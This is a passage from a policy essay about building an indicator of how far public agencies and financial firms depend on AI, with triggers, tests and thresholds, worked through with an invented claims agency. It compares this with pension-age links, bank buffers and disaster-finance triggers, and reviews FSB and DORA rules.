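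A link can also work as designed but rely on an inaccurate or incomplete indicator. *Understanding decision making around changing the State Pension age* (Picken, Groom and colleagues, 2023) found that every OECD country that automatically links pensions to life expectancy calculates it from current death rates. Because death rates usually keep falling, this understates how long people will live, and pensions cost more than planned. A national average also hides the fact that people in poorer groups tend to die younger, so a higher pension age takes a larger share of their retirement.

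It is hard to tell whether links bring earlier action. The OECD's *Public pensions* projects that the normal pension age for men will rise in 20 of its 38 member countries, nine because of a link and 11 without one. Picken and colleagues report that later pension ages increase employment and help public finances, but this is evidence for raising the age, whether by formula or by parliamentary decision.

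### What made the difference

| | Agreed in advance | Graded response | Who could override it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank buffer | Regulator's authority; banks supply the capital | Yes, from 0 to 2.5% | The regulator, if it explains why | Regulator can release the buffer at once |
| Somali warnings | Neither money nor authority | No | Nobody had to, as no action was due | No arrangement; agencies risked their reputations |
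| Bangladeshi cash | Money and authority | No, one fixed payment | Nobody, under the plan, after the second trigger | Poor families keep the money |
| Pension-age links | Authority, in law | Yes, by a few months at a time | Parliament | Next calculation corrects the age |

Advance agreement probably explains much of the speed in Bangladesh, where WFP paid three days after the second trigger. But the payments totaled only about $1.2 million, the recipients had mobile phones, and no armed group blocked delivery. Somalia needed several hundred times as much money during a war. The claim that the trigger saved 100 days also rests on a comparison with a single earlier flood.

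The Bank of England built up its capital buffer for banks while the indicator-based guide stood at zero, so the guide did not trigger this early action. Having a buffer to release was still useful. In March 2020 the Bank estimated that cutting the buffer would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, though this was how much banks could lend, not how much they lent because of the cut.

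A graded response reduces the effect of errors in the indicator. At a gap of 6 points, an error of one point changes the bank buffer by about 0.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets. With a single cut-off, the same error could trigger or prevent a full response, so officials who are unsure of their figures have a reason to wait. Bangladesh reduced this problem by using the less certain ten-day forecast only to start phone calls and the five-day forecast to release money.

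Letting governments override a trigger helped in Britain, where the indicator was misleading, but hurt in Slovakia, where the indicator was sound and the result was unpopular. Britain's pension age has no automatic link. The law requires the government to review it every six years, so ministers have to consider the question, but they can postpone the decision, as they did in 2023 over when to raise the age to 68. Canada's public pension has a stronger rule. If forecasts show that the scheme is running short of money, politicians can choose any remedy, but if they cannot agree on one, adjustments already written into law take effect.

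## What an indicator of AI dependence would need

Triggers in other fields, together with the model, suggest six requirements for an indicator of AI dependence. The indicator should measure whether work could continue without AI, and it should show the accumulated level of dependence as well as the yearly change. Specified levels should trigger specified actions, and one body should be accountable for those actions. The first action should be cheap, and the government should fix the size of later ones in advance.

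### Measuring what staff can do without AI

Consider an invented agency that has to decide 10,000 claims a month. All its figures are illustrative. It starts with 500 staff, who can each decide 20 claims a month unaided. In year 1 it gives everyone an AI tool, and from then on it cuts 60 posts a year. From year 2 the remaining staff also get slower at unaided work, because they rarely practise it. The agency's dependence is:

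dependence = 1 − (staff × claims each can decide unaided) ÷ caseload

| Year | AI adoption | Staff | Unaided claims per person | Dependence | Hires needed for full manual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 440 | 20 | 12% | 60 |
| 2 | 100% | 380 | 19 | 27.8% | 147 |
| 3 | 100% | 320 | 18 | 42.4% | 236 |
| 4 | 100% | 260 | 17 | 55.8% | 329 |
| 5 | 100% | 200 | 16 | 68% | 425 |

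As in the benefits office, adoption stays at 100 per cent while dependence rises. The fall in staff numbers explains most of the rise. If the 200 people left in year 5 could still decide 20 claims each, dependence would be 60 per cent, so lost skill accounts for the other 8 points. Lost skill also makes recovery more expensive. Between years 2 and 5 the shortfall in claims grows 2.4 times, while the number of hires needed to cover it grows 2.9 times, assuming that recruits work at the same speed as existing staff.

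The fall from 20 claims to 16 is a guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, argues that each decision to rely on AI makes independent action slightly harder, but does not measure the effect. The Polish colonoscopy study is better evidence that skills can fade, though it covers a very different job, so an agency would have to test its own staff.

It could do so by having 30 randomly chosen people work without the tool for a month. In year 3, staff each decide about 31 claims a month with the tool and 18 without it, so the test would delay about 400 claims, or 4 per cent of the month's total. If people's unaided output has a standard deviation of 4 claims, the estimate of dependence would have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. The test could then distinguish 42 per cent dependence from 30 per cent, but not from 40 per cent. It should count only correct decisions,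 because people who have lost skill may work as fast as before but make more mistakes.

Dependence can also rise without staff cuts. If the caseload grew to 12,500 in year 1 while staff stayed at 440, dependence would be 29.6 per cent instead of 12 per cent. An agency that reported only its staffing would miss this increase.

### Tying actions to levels

Suppose the law sets three triggers for this agency. The table shows the reading at the point when the agency would first notice it had passed each trigger, assuming staff and skill decline evenly within each year.

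| Trigger | Action due | Yearly readings | Quarterly readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | A public report | 27.8% (year 2) | 16.1% |
| 30% | A drill in which the whole agency works without AI | 42.4% (year 3) | 31.6% |
| 50% | A halt to staff cuts | 55.8% (year 4) | 52.6% |

The report has to show the level of dependence, because the yearly change is misleading here. Dependence rises by 15.8 points in year 2, then by 14.6, 13.4 and 12.2 points over the next three years. A minister who saw only those figures would think the problem was easing, even though by year 5 an outage would leave two-thirds of the claims undecided.

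In the model, a trigger lowers C, the signal strength needed for a full response, because officials no longer have to win a new argument before acting. With a signal of 0.3 a quarter and no partial response, cutting C from 3 to 1 moves the first response from quarter 11 to quarter 4 and reduces its size from 3.3 to 1.2.

If the government forgets part of the backlog, a lower threshold still leaves some of it uncorrected. Suppose it forgets 15 per cent of the backlog each quarter, which prevented any response when C was 3. With C at 1, it would respond every five quarters, but only to the 1.11 it remembered of the 1.5 that had built up. After 30 quarters, the benefits office from the earlier sections would have lost 22.5 clerks and regained fewer than 17. Publishing the level prevents this, because the next official can see the whole shortfall.

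An easy first step, such as a public report, lets a government respond to weak signals, which in the model means a higher λ. A report takes little to produce, so ministers have few reasons to refuse it. But it does not restore capacity, and in the model small responses mostly postpone the large step. The second trigger should therefore depend on the measured level, not on whether the agency has already acted.

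The drill restores a little skill, and it may also make dependence vivid in a way that a report cannot. Jones and Baumgartner recall that policy makers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated prisoner abuse there as irrelevant until photographs appeared. If an agency tried to work without AI for a day and failed, the failure could have a similar effect, at a time and on a scale that the agency had chosen. The drill would also test things that a sample of 30 people cannot, such as whether staff can open a case file when the tool is down.

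Halting staff cuts would slow the rise in dependence, but might not stop it. If the agency kept all 260 staff from year 4 while their unaided output fell to 16 claims, dependence would still rise to 58.4 per cent in year 5. The agency would also need its staff to practise working unaided regularly.

Fixing the size of later steps is meant to cap β, the multiplier on the response, at 1, so that a late correction does not become an overreaction. In the agency's case, the law would specify a halt to cuts at 50 per cent but not a ban on the tool. A minister would then have a proportionate response to announce after an outage. The minister could still announce a ban as well, and parliament could repeal the law, as parliaments have done with statutory pension links.

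Someone must also have the job of responding. Jones and Baumgartner point out that institutions correct errors by giving people incentives to do so. For instance, a legislator who misjudges voters loses the next election. They expect policy to be less erratic where these incentives work well. Legislators don't lose elections over an agency's unaided output, so the law would have to create the incentive. For example, the national auditor could publish the reading, and the responsible ministry would have 60 days to take the action or explain to parliament why it won't. If the ministry did neither, the action would take effect automatically. The agency's budget should already include money for the drill, since the forecasters in Somalia had no funds to go with their warnings.

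### How much capacity to restore

Bringing dependence back to zero is probably the wrong aim. In year 5 the agency would need 425 hires, so each of its 200 remaining staff would have to train about two people. In year 2 it would have needed 147 hires, with 380 people available to train them. Keeping the 425 posts as a reserve would also cost £17 million a year, at £40,000 per post. If the tool fails for one month every ten years, the reserve would prevent delays to 6,800 claims in that time, at a cost of £25,000 per claim.

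Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 claims are urgent. Staff could decide 4,420 claims by hand in year 4, enough to cover the urgent ones, but only 3,200 in year 5, so 800 urgent claims would wait. The agency could close that gap with 50 hires instead of 425. Each extra claim decided would still cost £25,000, because each recruit can decide 16 claims either way, but the spending would help the people whom delay hurts most.

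Even 50 hires may not be the best remedy. If the agency instead paid £1,000 on account to each of the 800 urgent claimants, it would lose at most £800,000 per outage, and only if none of them turned out to be eligible. Fifty posts would cost £20 million over the decade. Reserve staff look better if they do useful work in normal times, such as hearing appeals or checking the tool's decisions, or if an outage lasts much longer than a month.

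*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests keeping delegation reversible in practice, which is a more sensible aim than full restoration. It notes that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but still be unable to because it has no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for changing over. Payments on account would be one such fallback. They would remove much of the harm but leave the agency's dependence at 68 per cent, so the indicator should be used to ask what would happen to claimants, not as a target.

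### What existing rules and indices measure

Financial regulators have done the most official work on the subject. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates them internationally, and its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 survey responses, almost all from national authorities. Most of the authorities collected some data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more than once a year. With yearly readings, dependence in the invented agency reaches almost twice the first trigger before anyone notices.

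The FSB proposes dozens of indicators. Several concern dependence on outside suppliers, such as the number of critical AI services that come from a single provider and the time needed to switch to another. In Britain, firms obtained 33 per cent of their AI uses from third parties in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most-used model providers accounted for 44 per cent of the providers that firms named, up from 18 per cent.

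These figures show how hard it might be to replace a supplier, but not how much work a bank could do without AI. The FSB has not set a level that would trigger action. Authorities that ask which AI services are critical mostly rely on the firms' own judgment. British firms rated about 16 per cent of their third-party AI uses as highly material, but nobody has checked those ratings by switching the services off.

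Unplanned outages sometimes test how much firms depend on AI. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and the volume and volatility of share trading. Regulators could ask every supervised firm to record how much work it completed during each outage, which would cost far less than a drill.

In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices to help financial institutions adopt AI responsibly. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), lists among the topics human oversight and performance management, which matter to dependence but do not measure it.

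The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA covers information technology in general, not AI in particular. When a firm buys a service that supports a critical or important function, it must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. The firm must test the plan sufficiently, review it periodically, and identify how it would move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house. Of existing rules, this one comes closest to requiring that delegation be reversible.

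DORA also specifies who must act. Firms report to their national authorities every year, and the authorities pass the combined results to an EU-level forum that assesses the sector's dependence on suppliers. European regulators name the suppliers that are critical to the whole sector and appoint a lead overseer for each.

The law still leaves three gaps. A bank can satisfy the exit rule by moving from one AI supplier to another, so it may never find out whether its staff could do the work themselves. The supplier rules do not cover tools that the bank built for itself. The yearly report gives the number of new arrangements, not the total, so a bank that bought one AI tool and then cut staff for five years would report one new arrangement in the first year and none after that. Firms must keep a full register, but supervisors see it only if they ask.

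Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including AI's share of GDP, tracked separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Most of these measure delegation or influence. They could give early warning of a loss of human control that measuring an agency's unaided output would miss, but they do not show what people could still do without AI.

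*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a Dependency Ratio, which divides the AI's performance alone by that of people and AI together. It treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1 as a sign that the AI dominates. The name is misleading because the formula leaves out how well people perform alone. If the AI scores 90 by itself and 100 with its users, the ratio is 0.9 whether those users would score 95 or 10 without it. The paper tests the ratio only in a simulation that assumes a fixed value for the AI's performance.

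*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to the right question for individuals. It classifies real conversations with Anthropic's Claude by how far they might disempower the user. At the lowest level of its reliance scale, users function normally without AI, while at a higher level they struggle to function and feel distress when it is unavailable. But users have access to the AI in every conversation in the data, so the classifier has to infer from what they write how they would cope without it.

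These measures give very different results for the invented agency. The third row is based on the assumption that the tool could decide 9,000 of the 10,000 claims by itself, and the fourth on the assumption that the agency is covered by DORA as a bank would be.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 100% | 100% |
| AI services supporting critical work | 1 | 1 |
| Dependency Ratio | 0.9 | 0.9 |
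| New supplier arrangements reported that year | 1 | 0 |
| Dependence | 12% | 68% |

### Gaming and false alarms

An agency that wants to keep cutting staff could lower its measured dependence in several ways. It could count managers who no longer decide claims, or coach people before the test and give them easy cases. It could also argue that its tool does not count as AI. The FSB found similar disagreement among firms, some of which call a bought-in model "third-party" after modifying it, while others call it "internally developed". The law should therefore list the systems to be switched off for the test, and someone outside the agency should choose the people, the claims and the date.

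DORA offers a precedent for this independence. Financial firms that must test their defences with simulated attacks may use their own staff as testers only if the authority approves and has checked for conflicts of interest. Even then, the threat intelligence must come from outside the firm.

A sharp cut-off invites another kind of gaming, because an agency could hold its dependence at 49 per cent indefinitely. A graded rule would leave less to gain. For instance, the share of claims that staff must decide by hand each month could rise from zero at 30 per cent dependence to a maximum of 10 per cent at 50:

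share by hand = 10% × (dependence − 30) ÷ 20

At 42.4 per cent dependence, staff would decide 620 claims a month by hand, which would occupy about 34 people. This would give staff practice and the agency a continuous measure of unaided output, and the upper limit would cap the response. However, work would be slower every month, even if the tool never failed.

False alarms matter more as the actions become more expensive. If true dependence were 48 per cent, a test of 30 people would give a reading above 50 per cent about one time in six. Requiring two such readings in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to about one in thirty, but with quarterly tests it would also delay a justified halt by three months. One reading is enough for the public report, since an unnecessary report wastes little. An unnecessary halt would keep 60 people in post for another year at a cost of £2.4 million,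 though the agency could resume its cuts afterwards.

### Locking on to the new indicator

A successful dependence index could become another case of indicator lock. An agency with all its original staff would score zero even if those staff approved whatever the tool recommended, and the index would not measure whether the recommendations were fair. National averages would hide the worst cases. If nine agencies of equal size had no dependence and a tenth had 68 per cent, the average would be 6.8 per cent, well below the first trigger.

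Each agency should therefore publish its own level, its error rate, and the number of urgent claims it could decide without AI. It should also publish how long it would need to switch to another supplier, because losing one supplier is a different risk from losing all AI. A longer list would bring back the problem Simon described, that information uses up attention. Some authorities told the FSB that surveys should be cut to a few high-value questions, and one said its simple questions had led to a very high response rate.

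### Who sets the levels

No calculation can show that 15, 30 and 50 per cent are the right triggers for every agency. The choice depends on how much delay people should have to bear, and those who make it may have something to gain. Agencies and AI suppliers would benefit from high triggers, and staff unions from low ones. Claimants have the most at stake and are probably the least organised. Respondents to the FSB's draft practices included the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and several insurance bodies (FSB, 2026), which know the industry well but have an interest in light rules.

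The agency can at least derive its highest trigger from a public promise. If it must always be able to decide 4,000 urgent claims, it can tolerate dependence of up to 60 per cent. A halt at 50 per cent then leaves a margin of 1,000 claims for errors in the test and further loss of skill. People may disagree about which claims are urgent, but that is a question about how to treat claimants, and parliament can settle it before anyone knows the readings. Keeping the promise also requires staff to identify urgent claims without the tool, and a drill would have to confirm that they can.

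### When reliance is efficient

Some people would object that dependence isn't harmful in itself. Offices depend completely on electricity, and nobody requires them to be able to work through a power cut. The invented agency saves £12 million a year by running with 300 fewer people. Avoiding AI also has dangers. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, agrees with the FSB in its *Response to Consultation* that a bank can create risk by not adopting AI, for example in detecting fraud.

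This objection holds for much of what agencies do. A full reserve for the invented agency would cost £25,000 for each claim saved from a month's delay, which would be hard to defend. The first two triggers therefore require only information and practice, and even the third lets the agency keep using AI for every claim.

The comparison with electricity also shows the limits of the objection. Hospitals use the public supply but keep and test generators for the equipment that keeps patients alive. They can decide how many to buy because they have long experience of power cuts. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and how much reserve is worth keeping depends heavily on how long an outage lasts. If the agency lost its tool for a year instead of a month, the cost of the full reserve would fall from £25,000 to about £2,100 per claim. A legal ban could cause a year-long outage, as could the discovery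 of a serious flaw in a model that many agencies share.

Somebody also has to judge whether reliance is efficient. The agency in the example saved money on 60 posts each year, but nobody ever compared the total saving with the 6,800 claims it could no longer decide by itself. If the agency published the 6,800 figure and parliament accepted the risk, its dependence would be a policy, and it would be easier to judge whether a later outage was due to bad luck or bad planning.
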